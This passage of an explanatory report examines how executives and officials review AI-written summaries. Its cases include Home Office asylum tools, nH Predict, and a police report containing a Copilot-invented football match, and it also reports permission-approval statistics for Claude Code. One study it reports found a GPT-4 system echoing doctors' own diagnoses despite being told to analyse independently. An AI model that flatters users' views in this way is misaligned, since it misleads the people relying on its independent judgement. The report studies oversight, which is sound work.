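The Home Office has also refused to publish the instruction behind the summaries, and it has never publicly named the model. Open Rights Group identifies the model from documents as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Illingworth tried to reconstruct the instruction. Without the original, outsiders cannot tell whether the model left out a fact by mistake or because it was told to omit that kind of detail.

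Critics also doubt the time saving. Illingworth argues that caseworkers save the 23 minutes by reading less of the transcript, which would undercut the promise that they still read everything. That may be partly right, but people also read faster when they already know the outline of a case, and the pilot did not separate the two effects. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing and the mix of cases could also have changed, so the fall is not good evidence against the tool.

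A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official notes about applicants' home countries. It does give references, and pilot users said it provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries. But a user can be satisfied with a reference without opening it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the references supported the text. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool by August 2026.

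Campaigners have objected since the pilot. *Computing*'s *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes the group Foxglove, which wanted the roll-out paused because of the 9%. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector is considering an investigation. The Home Office says the tools only assist trained caseworkers and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

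### Measuring a newer system

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. In a trial that ASIC ran in early 2024, assessors rated AI summaries well below those written by staff, but the trial used Llama 2, which is even more outdated.

Even a recent error rate from somewhere else would be only a rough guide for the manufacturer, because the rate depends on the documents, the instruction and what counts as an error. The company can measure its own rate by having reviewers check past summaries. Checking all 40 claims in each of 20 summaries would take about 40 hours. If 16 of the 800 claims were wrong, the error rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point, with a wider margin if the errors cluster in a few summaries. Reviewers should measure omissions separately, by reading source pages before the summary, and repeat both tests when the vendor changes the model.

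### A second model, a second summary or a human critic

Checking by hand takes time, so companies may prefer to have a tool or another person look for errors first. The three main options differ most in which of the first summarizer's blind spots they share.

| Method | Best at finding | Blind spots it may share with the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the summary against the file | Wrong claims and bad links | The loaded documents, the instruction, and habits common to both models |
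| Two models summarise the file independently | Facts that one model left out | The loaded documents, the length limit, and habits common to both models |
| A person writes a counter-summary from the file | Missing reasons to refuse | The loaded documents, and everything else if she starts from the AI summary |

A second model can check all 40 claims in minutes. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong claims and its misses are independent of the first model's errors. If people correct what it flags, the chance of at least one remaining wrong claim falls from 55% to about 8%. If the two models tend to misread the same tables and the second catches half the errors, the chance falls only to 33%. The second model will also flag some correct claims. If it flags 5% of them, it will raise about three flags per summary in total, and roughly a quarter of those will be real errors. A person can review three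 flags much faster than 40 claims.

The second model needs the source file. Alessa and colleagues asked small, older models to judge, without a source, whether news items and false versions of them were true. A version of Llama 3 judged both versions correctly for 26% of older items and 21% of items that appeared after its training. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Current models would surely do better, but none could have learned the supplier's contracts in training.

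A source also isn't enough if it is another summary. British immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to check whether a draft decision addresses the matters raised in a case, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If Copilot compares the draft only with summaries of the evidence, it cannot find a fact that those summaries left out. A participant in the roundtables for Pantelides's guide said AI is "quite good at identifying the gaps" in a board paper. That seems plausible for a gap such as a missing section on customers, which a model can detect from the paper alone. But this is one person's opinion, and a software vendor helped write the guide.

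Two independent summaries are better for catching omissions. If each has a one-in-five chance of leaving out the cancellation clause and the chances are independent, both will leave it out 4% of the time. If the second leaves it out in 60% of the cases where the first does, both will leave it out 12% of the time. To keep the summaries as independent as possible, the company should use models from different developers and have different people write the instructions. In Rickman's care-notes study, Gemma's summaries differed between men and women in ways that Llama 3's did not, which supports using different models.

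The overlap between two summaries also gives a rough estimate of how many material facts are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch and count the marked fish in the next. Suppose each summary contains 40 material facts and 30 of them appear in both. Together they contain 50. If the summaries are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 53, so roughly three material facts are missing from both. Summaries from models that tend to pick the same facts overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low, so the number missing is probably at least three.

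A counter-summary written by a person takes the most time. Reading all 720 pages at two minutes each takes 24 hours, or three working days, though someone who reads only the contracts, loans and leases might finish in one. The writer has two pages to argue that the company should not buy the supplier. Because she is looking for ways the company could lose money, she is much more likely to notice a cancellation clause than a model told to cover "price and risks". Her summary will be one-sided, so the committee needs to read it alongside the first one. She should read the file before she sees the first summary, because if she starts by arguing against its 40 claims, she will be limited to the topics it selected.

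For the supplier, it makes sense to pair a second model with a human critic, because the model can check every claim and the critic can look for what is missing. But if the software could not read the scanned lease and the critic works from the same loaded files, neither will find it. The critic therefore needs the seller's own index and permission to ask for anything listed there that she cannot find.

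## Getting a real judgement before sign-off

By this stage the committee chair has a summary with a quotation beside each claim, and perhaps a critic's two-page case against the purchase. She could still approve it without forming a view of her own. The order in which she reads, asks questions and decides can make that less likely.

### The order of review

| Step | What it guards against | Time |
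|---|---|---|
| Write a provisional view and what would change it | Taking over the summary's view and later remembering it as her own | 30 minutes |
| Read set parts of the source file | Knowing only what the summary includes | 4 hours |
| Read the summary and the case against | Judging the whole deal by the parts she happened to read | 30 minutes |
| Question someone who knows the case | Missing what nobody wrote down | 1 hour |
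| Decide and write the reasons | Signing a conclusion she can't defend | 1 hour |

That comes to seven hours. A chair who allows ten hours for a high-tier decision has three left for the committee meeting and any remaining tasks.

The chair needs a one-page brief from a colleague to form a view on the first day. It should cover the price, what the supplier makes and why the company wants to buy it. Her note can be short: "I'm leaning towards buying because we depend on their parts. I would change my mind over anything that could cost them a tenth of their revenue." The summary owner needs the part about revenue but not her leaning, because a manager who hears that the chair wants to buy may well start looking for reasons to buy.

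Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar order for accountants. In their design, the software hides the model's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The accountant then sees the output, with a source location for each claim and a list of missing information, answers questions about it, and signs a conclusion that may differ from the model's. They have not tested whether accountants judge better this way. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and that busy professionals may treat the checks as a formality.

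### Judging before seeing the AI output

Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice helps people reject bad advice, but it also makes them more likely to reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. When it disagreed and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

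People who form their own view first still shift towards the AI's. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so someone who started at 40% and saw 60% would end near 50%. They moved whether or not the AI's estimate was better than their own, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

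With two AI advisers, a person's first view counts for even less. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on the person's first forecast, 0.37 on a company's AI system and 0.28 on a personal one. If the chair first valued the supplier at 100 million, and the company's system estimated 120 million and her personal one 130 million, her final valuation under those weights would be about 116 million.

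How firmly people hold a first view seems to depend on their confidence, even after allowing for whether they were right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of two would have about a 25% chance at four. The researchers had only 27 participants and ran this analysis after the fact, but the result is a reason for the chair to write down what would change her mind as well as how sure she is.

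*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports results from a simulated medical emergency in which the AI's recommendation was sometimes wrong. Of the participants who had already answered correctly when a wrong recommendation appeared, 29 kept their answer and at most two switched to a wrong one. Of the 12 who answered only after it appeared, half were wrong. This difference may overstate how much answering first protects people, because the participants chose when to answer, and those who waited were probably less sure to begin with.

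The best test of whether people should make their own judgement before consulting AI is a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Some doctors consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start of each case, while others wrote their own answers first and then consulted it. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who started with the AI scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that judging first makes people more accurate.

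The study also found an unexpected problem with judging first. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system tended to agree with them, even though it had been told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers. The chair should therefore avoid telling any AI system that helps with the summary which way she is leaning. She can still give it her questions, since "What could cost the supplier a tenth of its revenue?" doesn't reveal which answer she hopes for.

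Both groups of doctors had the whole case in front of them, so the AI could influence how they read the evidence but not which evidence they saw. A chair who starts with the summary sees only the 40 facts it includes. For her, reading part of the source file first probably matters more than writing down a view first.

In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, summaries also had much less influence when shoppers read them after the customer reviews rather than before. The experiment offers some reassurance to a chair who has already read the summary. When reviews contradicted what shoppers had read so far, only 22.5% of attitude ratings stayed the same, compared with 46.2% when a summary was the contradicting source. The chair may never get to the source, though. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis which found that people who see an AI summary in their search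 results are less likely to click on the links below it. Similarly, a chair who reads the summary on Monday and plans to read the contracts on Wednesday may feel by then that she already knows the deal, and skip them.

### Choosing 120 pages

The chair can't spend the 24 hours it would take to read the whole file. In four hours, at two minutes a page, she can read 120 pages, a sixth of the file. If she picked them at random, she would have a one-in-six chance of reading the cancellation clause on page 412, so somebody has to choose the pages carefully.

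The AI system that wrote the summary should not choose which source pages the chair reads. It would probably miss page 412 again, and the chair would think she had checked the source when she had only seen the model's selection twice. Nor should the choice go to the manager who drafted the decision paper, who wants the deal to go through, or to the summary owner, who would be choosing the test of his own work. The critic who wrote the counter-summary is better placed to choose, because she has searched the file for reasons to refuse. Software can help by searching for phrases such as "change of control" and suggesting pages to add, but it should not be allowed to remove pages from the list.

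For the supplier, the critic might assign the contracts with the largest customers (60 pages), the loans and leases (25), and the audits and site-visit notes (20), then pick the last 15 pages at random. Only the random pages don't depend on someone's idea of what matters.

Some chairs will have four hours for the entire review. If the provisional view takes 15 minutes, the summary 15, the questions 45 and the written decision 30, they have 2 hours and 15 minutes left, which is enough to read 67 pages. That still covers the customer contracts.

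The committee can cover much more by dividing some of the reading. If all five members read the same 60 pages of contracts and each also reads 60 pages that no other member reads, they cover 360 pages, half the file. Each member would have to tell the others about anything worrying, and some would do this badly. But they would arrive knowing different things, which they wouldn't if they had all read only the same two pages.

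### Questions that interrupt the reader

Designers of medical and aviation procedures have long used "cognitive forcing functions", small obstacles meant to make a person stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and others, in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Users found the most effective prompts the most frustrating, and busy people get round procedures that annoy them. Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with AI explanations, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

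Huang and colleagues ask the accountant three questions after the model's output appears: how much the accountant agrees with the recommendation, on a scale from one to seven; what evidence only the accountant or only the model used; and where the accountant's reasoning differs from the model's. The question about evidence seems the most useful for an AI summary. The chair can give an agreement rating in two seconds, but she can't answer the evidence question unless she has looked at something besides the summary.

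For the supplier, the chair might answer these after reading the summary:

- What did I find in the source pages that the summary leaves out or puts differently?
- Which single claim, if false, would change my vote, and who has checked it?
- What would the critic say is the best reason to refuse?

General warnings about AI are probably less useful. Wang and colleagues point out that their shoppers were already sceptical of AI summaries but were influenced anyway, so telling them to trust AI less might have changed little. A chair who compares her final view with her note from Monday can see how much her view has changed and ask why.

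### Talking to someone who knows the case

The evidence about executives comes from an experiment reported in *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, one month ahead. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), everyone first looked at a recent price chart and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone submitted a revised forecast.

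The executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the revised forecasts were less accurate than the original ones for the ChatGPT users and more accurate for the peer groups. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

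The study's design limits how far the result generalizes. All the forecasts were about Nvidia's share price, so caution improved accuracy only because that price came in lower than the optimists expected. In a month when it soared, the ChatGPT users might have made the more accurate forecasts. No group reconsidered without help, and none used both ChatGPT and colleagues. The version of ChatGPT also had no live market data, which a current tool would normally have.

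Other research suggests that the optimism was not limited to Nvidia. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models put too much weight on a share's recent performance, although short-term returns tend to reverse, and that changing the instructions did little to correct this. Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by Green give the models' average forecast as about 2% a month, compared with an actual return of 1.12%. Compounded over a year, that is about 27% instead of 14%. The models were too pessimistic, however, about how well a share might do in a very good month.

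Decision papers usually contain forecasts as well as summaries of source files. If a supplier's sales have risen for three years and a manager asks a chatbot to predict the fourth, it may just extend the trend. But the supplier's sales director might know that all the growth came from one customer, whose contract can end at 30 days' notice.

That knowledge is the reason for the fourth step. The executives got something different from their peers, who presumably knew no more about Nvidia than they did and could only moderate each other's enthusiasm. The chair needs to talk to somebody with first-hand knowledge, such as the lawyer who read the contracts or the chief engineer who said the foundations wouldn't be ready. Two questions are worth asking every time: "What would you have put in the summary that isn't there?" and "What are you worried about that you didn't write down?" If possible,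 this person should gain nothing from the purchase. When only people on the deal team know enough, she should talk to two of them separately.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend continuing to use AI but combining it with discussion. To do this, the committee could have each member write down a provisional vote before the meeting, so that the first person to speak doesn't sway the other four.

### The sign-off form

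A sign-off form records the five steps. The example below is filled in for the supplier purchase, with invented names and details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to buy the supplier at the agreed price |
| Accountable owner | Anna Hale, committee chair, with power to refuse |
| Summary owner | Tom Reid, finance manager, outside the deal team |
| Provisional view | Monday, before seeing the summary: "Leaning towards buying, because we depend on their parts. I would change my mind over anything that could cost them a tenth of their revenue." |
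| Source pages read | 120 of 720: customer contracts, loans and leases, audits and site-visit notes, 15 random pages. The critic chose the list. |
| AI summary | Version 3, with 40 claims. A second analyst checked all 40 and corrected one. The file holds the model's name, the instruction and the source versions. |
| Missing from the summary | The largest customer (38% of revenue) can cancel on 30 days' notice if the supplier changes hands (page 412). |
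| People questioned | The contracts lawyer; the supplier's chief engineer |
| Open point 1 | Cancellation clause. Addressed: see the condition below. |
| Open point 2 | The defect figure covers two plants of five. Accepted, because the seller will pay for defects found in the first year. |
| Open point 3 | The next two customers won't commit in writing. Accepted, because the price still makes sense if one of them leaves. |
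| Decision | Buy, but only if the largest customer first agrees in writing to stay |
| Reasons | "Without this customer the supplier is worth far less than we are paying. With it, the price is fair and we secure our parts." |
| Best case against | "We could sign a long supply contract instead and keep our money. I think a rival would then buy them." |
| What changed since Monday | The condition. I would have voted for an unconditional purchase. |
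| What would show I was wrong | The largest customer cuts its orders by a fifth within a year. Review in twelve months. |
| Signed | Anna Hale, Thursday, 16:40 |

The open points follow a rule from Huang and colleagues. Every unsupported or contested claim goes on a list, and each one needs a written outcome before the decision is final, which can be "addressed", "accepted with reason" or "decision withheld". In their invented example, an accountant multiplies a loan of 1,000,000 by a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss, and gets 12,000. The arithmetic is right, but the accountant hasn't established whether the method suits the loan, so the figure stays in the record while the conclusion is withheld. The chair could likewise record that the price is 12% below comparable deals and wait for the customer's reply before deciding.

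"Accepted with reason" is the outcome most open to abuse. If a defect figure for five plants rests on audits that don't cover them all, writing that the committee accepts the figure doesn't strengthen the evidence, a point Huang and colleagues stress about weak evidence in general. If most of the points on a form are marked "accepted", the reasons are worth checking again.

The chair should write the reasons herself, without AI, because a language model could produce two fluent sentences for any decision, including one she had not thought about. She should also write each entry at the time it describes. If she fills in Monday's view on Thursday, she will probably remember having been more cautious than she was. The software can record the time of each entry and lock the form once she signs, but entries made in the right order don't prove that her judgement was sound.

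The full form is too much for smaller decisions. For the two-year haulage contract, four lines would be enough to record what I thought at first, what I read, what I decided, and why.

### A log of approvals and a record of reasons

Most companies already have software that would log an approval as something like "Thursday, 16:40, A. Hale, supplier purchase, approved". That entry shows who approved what and when, but it would look the same if Hale had never opened the file.

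TechTarget, a trade publication, calls this kind of log an audit trail and contrasts it with a "decision trail", which must include the evidence that was available, what the AI system did with it, what the reviewer saw, what she accepted, edited or questioned, which policy applied, and who owned the result. Suppose the customer leaves after all. The board can learn from the log only that Hale approved the purchase. It needs the decision record to see that she knew about the clause, made consent a condition, and either obtained it or didn't. If the clause isn't in the record, the board knows to look at the summary and the reading list.

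A record of reasons can also embarrass the company, and lawyers may advise keeping it short. Hale has written down the best argument against her own decision, and an opponent could quote it in court. But the log alone wouldn't show that she had thought about the decision. For decisions about individuals, the record may also help show the meaningful human involvement that matters under data protection law.

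Longer records aren't necessarily better. If the software saves every draft, click and chatbot exchange, someone investigating the purchase may have to go through a second 720-page file. The specimen record fits on two pages, with links to the rest.

### When human review makes results worse

In many experiments, people made an accurate system's results worse, so all this reading and questioning by the chair may not improve the result. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to distinguish lies from truth with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They would have done better by copying the model, making 100 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 240.

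Vaccaro and others' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found the same pattern more widely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

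Reviewers also can't be counted on to catch the AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2023 study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence, where human help should matter most. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when it was wrong. They adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

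Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, adds examples from business. In one test of legal research, lawyers scored 69% and ChatGPT 74%. In another study, ads made entirely by AI drew 19% more clicks, while ads that people made and AI then edited did worse than ads made by people alone. These are weaker evidence against review, because nobody in either study reviewed finished AI work. Kahn also describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT beat both ChatGPT and doctors alone, provided ChatGPT went first. If he means the trial by Everett and colleagues, it found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it helped.

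So the objection is serious, and it probably gets stronger as models improve, because the AI will be better at more tasks. There are several replies, and they don't apply equally to every decision.

Researchers can say that a lie-detection model is right 90% of the time because they know who lied. Nobody knows the right answer for the supplier purchase, and the company won't make a thousand such purchases and average the results. The AI system in this case has also only condensed a file, so there is no verdict for the chair to wrongly reject. If the chair reads page 412, she adds something the system lacked, which puts her closer to the cases where the person knows more than the AI. A chair who overrules a good summary on a hunch is in the same position as the people in the experiments who did worse than the model.

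Some of the meta-analysis's findings are also more encouraging than its average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and others found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, and that combining people and AI led to losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content. The content-creation result doesn't help the chair much, though, because signing off a purchase is a decision task. People with AI also did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, which is the relevant comparison if a company is going to have a person decide anyway.

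The design of the review makes a large difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system in which the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the rest. The people saw evidence that the AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict. Together they reached 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone, and this kind of help did no harm when the AI was wrong. This suggests that an AI summary for an executive should contain quotations but no recommendation. But the benefit disappeared as the reviewers gained practice, and other forms of AI help became harmful.

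Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In a re-analysis of old experiments, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so on these figures it improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In their data, the AI was right 77% of the time. They did not run a live trial, and their calculation treats all errors as equally bad.

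The method suits decisions that come in large numbers and have two possible answers. For the 300 job applications, a personnel manager could read each letter and choose whom to interview while an AI system does the same separately. Berger and colleagues' tie-break rates ranged from 22% to 49%. At those rates, a second manager would have to read between 66 and 147 letters. The supplier purchase doesn't fit as well, since "buy if the customer agrees to stay" is neither yes nor no. The committee could still borrow the idea by having one member read the contracts and write down her vote before she reads the summary.

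The last reply is that someone has to answer for the decision, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. This is a good reason to have an accountable owner, but a poor reason to let her override a better system case by case. Where a company makes the same decision thousands of times, soon learns whether it was right, and finds that the AI system beats its reviewers, the owner should probably stop reviewing individual cases. She could set the limits, hear complaints and watch the error rate, much as a head of purchasing does when a system approves small orders. A company can do this for reordering packaging but not for buying the supplier, because it has no earlier purchases of that kind to show whether the system is better than the chair.

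## How sign-off becomes routine approval

For a decision like the supplier purchase, then, a person has to keep reviewing, and the review has to stay effective. It can become ineffective even while every step still takes place. People open the summary, wait a few seconds and approve it, and the approval log looks the same as when they read carefully.

### How a review decays

An analyst who releases sixty AI summaries a day probably started with fewer. Suppose in her first week she had four hours a day to review ten summaries, or 24 minutes each. At three minutes a claim, she could check eight of the 40 claims in each summary. If one summary in ten contained a single wrong claim, five of that week's 50 summaries would contain an error, and she would have a one-in-three chance of missing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

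Careful review probably starts to decay after a run of summaries that seem correct. A reviewer can reasonably relax about a tool that always seems to be right. Her manager relaxes too, and because the reviews go smoothly, he sends her more summaries without giving her more time.

| | Week 1 | Month 3 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries a day | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Minutes for each | 24 | 8 | 4 |
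| Claims she can check in each | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of finding a single wrong claim | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |

By month nine she receives 300 summaries a week, 30 of them wrong, and finds an error in fewer than one. On average, she now finds an error in one summary in 400, compared with one in 50 in week one. The number of wrong summaries she misses has risen from four a week to 29. A manager who trusts her correction log would conclude that the tool had become eight times as reliable, although it hadn't changed, and would have reason to send her even more summaries. The Home Office's caseworkers, who sent only seven reports to the error inbox in four months, may also have made their tool look more reliable than it was.

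Disagreeing also takes the analyst more work than agreeing. She can release a summary with one click, but to send one back she has to explain the problem and wait while the deal team argues. If that takes half an hour, she loses the time for seven other summaries. If she is right to object, the harm never happens and nobody thanks her, while an error she lets through may surface a year later with several other people's names on it. Some employers also measure reviewers by how closely they follow the software.

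Losing the skill to disagree takes longer. When the analyst still read contracts, she knew that a long supply contract nearly always has a termination clause, so a summary that didn't mention one looked odd. After a year of reading only summaries, she compares each one with other summaries, and the omission looks normal. Someone who joins that year may never learn what she knew. This is also the hardest cause to reverse, because a manager can cut the workload in a day but can't restore the year of contract reading she missed.

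Responsibility weakens as an AI summary passes from one person to the next, because each can honestly say they thought someone else had checked it. For example, an analyst may approve a contract summary with a single click, which appears in the record as "reviewed". The manager sees that word and drafts the decision paper without opening the contract. The chair then reads a note that two people checked the summary, but can't tell from it whether they spent two hours on it or each clicked once.

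This order is an inference from how each cause contributes to the next, and real organisations won't always follow it. An employer can reward agreement from the first day, while staff still have all their skill. Others assign the review to someone who never had the skill or the power to disagree.

### Measured approval habits

Some of the best recent figures on routine approval come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked for permission as it worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

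That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands are harmless and even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

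The fall from 17% to 5% fits the account of decay, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The 17% is more worrying, because it means five testers in six approved the dangerous command before they had much time to become tired or complacent. Decay can therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which usually makes people more careful.

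Users' own settings show the same pattern. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the tool run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users have stopped reviewing commands rather than reviewing them less carefully, and unlike the testers, they made that choice on their own machines.

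When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it starts work, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often, and users usually have an opinion about what the software should do. The 39% shows that users read plans and feel free to refuse them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step, since they may reject a plan only because they want a different feature. A decision paper for a committee is more like a plan than a single command, which gives the chair some reason to expect that members will read it and feel free to reject it.

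### nH Predict and the 1% target

Rewards for agreeing matter most in the case of nH Predict. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used this algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people. Staff had a forecast rather than an AI summary, but they faced the same choice of whether to follow it.

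STAT, a health news outlet, obtained internal documents about how NaviHealth managed that choice. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. STAT's account of its series, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and says employees who departed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

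Suppose a case manager has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, or 2,000 days in total. A 3% margin allows her 60 extra days, and a 1% margin allows her 20. With the 1% margin, she could let four patients stay five days longer, but she would then have no extra days for the other 96, however ill they were.

NaviHealth had a second layer of human review, made up of physicians with the medical authority to overrule the algorithm's forecast. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, these physicians deferred to the algorithm, according to Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The employees who argued for patients also had a target to meet. Loss of skill doesn't seem to have been the problem. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), the STAT reporter Bob Herman says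 that some UnitedHealth employees thought the algorithm created a "moral crisis", so they evidently could still tell when it was wrong, or believed they could.

The company disputes this account. In STAT's reporting, a NaviHealth spokesperson said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves only as a guide. After patients' representatives sued in Minnesota, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

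The company's statement could be accurate even if the target existed. If a person signs every decision, the algorithm doesn't formally decide anything. But if that person can lose her job for straying more than 1% from the forecast, it hardly matters that the forecast is only a guide. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but they don't show how many patients lost care they needed, which the plaintiffs have to prove.

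The complaint claims that over 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed, and Kelly, in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*, quotes its estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures are allegations, and the first can't give the error rate for all denials because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Together, though, they suggest that the company would learn little from its mistakes. If two in every 1,000 refused patients appeal and both win, the company has two corrections on record and no information about the other 998.

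### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety certificates for sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police. In a written report for the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, and no such match took place.

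Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, set out the sequence of events in a letter to the home secretary, describing his views as preliminary (Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The police briefed the group orally on October 7 and again on October 16, when it decided on the ban. The invented match appeared only in the written report for October 24, when the group met to reconsider the ban after public criticism. The match therefore can't have caused the original ban, though it was part of the case for keeping it.

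Other AI material may have arrived earlier. On October 10 the police commander in overall charge wrote to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that some of the questionable claims in that letter came from an AI search. The commander wrote that disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam was organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and that people had ended up in the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, went into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

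The October 24 report passed through several hands:

| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A member of police staff | Results of AI searches | Allegedly took no action to keep inaccurate results out of the briefings |
| The officer in charge of intelligence | No part in the report | Had no chance to check it |
| The officer who planned the operation | Material from many sources, some of it unvalidated | Wrote the report |
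| The most senior level of the force | The report | Approved it, it appears |
| The Safety Advisory Group | The report and earlier briefings | Reconsidered the ban, which stayed in place |

Anyone in this chain could have looked up the West Ham match in a minute. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it, which suggests she expected the police to have checked it. The police skipped their own intelligence unit, which exists to check such information. The committee of MPs also criticised the group for not challenging the police, but accepted that the group's members wouldn't have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Cooke found that the police argued so firmly, and sent so many senior officers, that the group had little option but to agree.

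Information about how the report was produced also failed to reach the chief constable, Craig Guildford. He told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping". On January 6, 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The MPs concluded that he had not intentionally misled them, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but they criticised his lack of curiosity after they had first asked him about AI.

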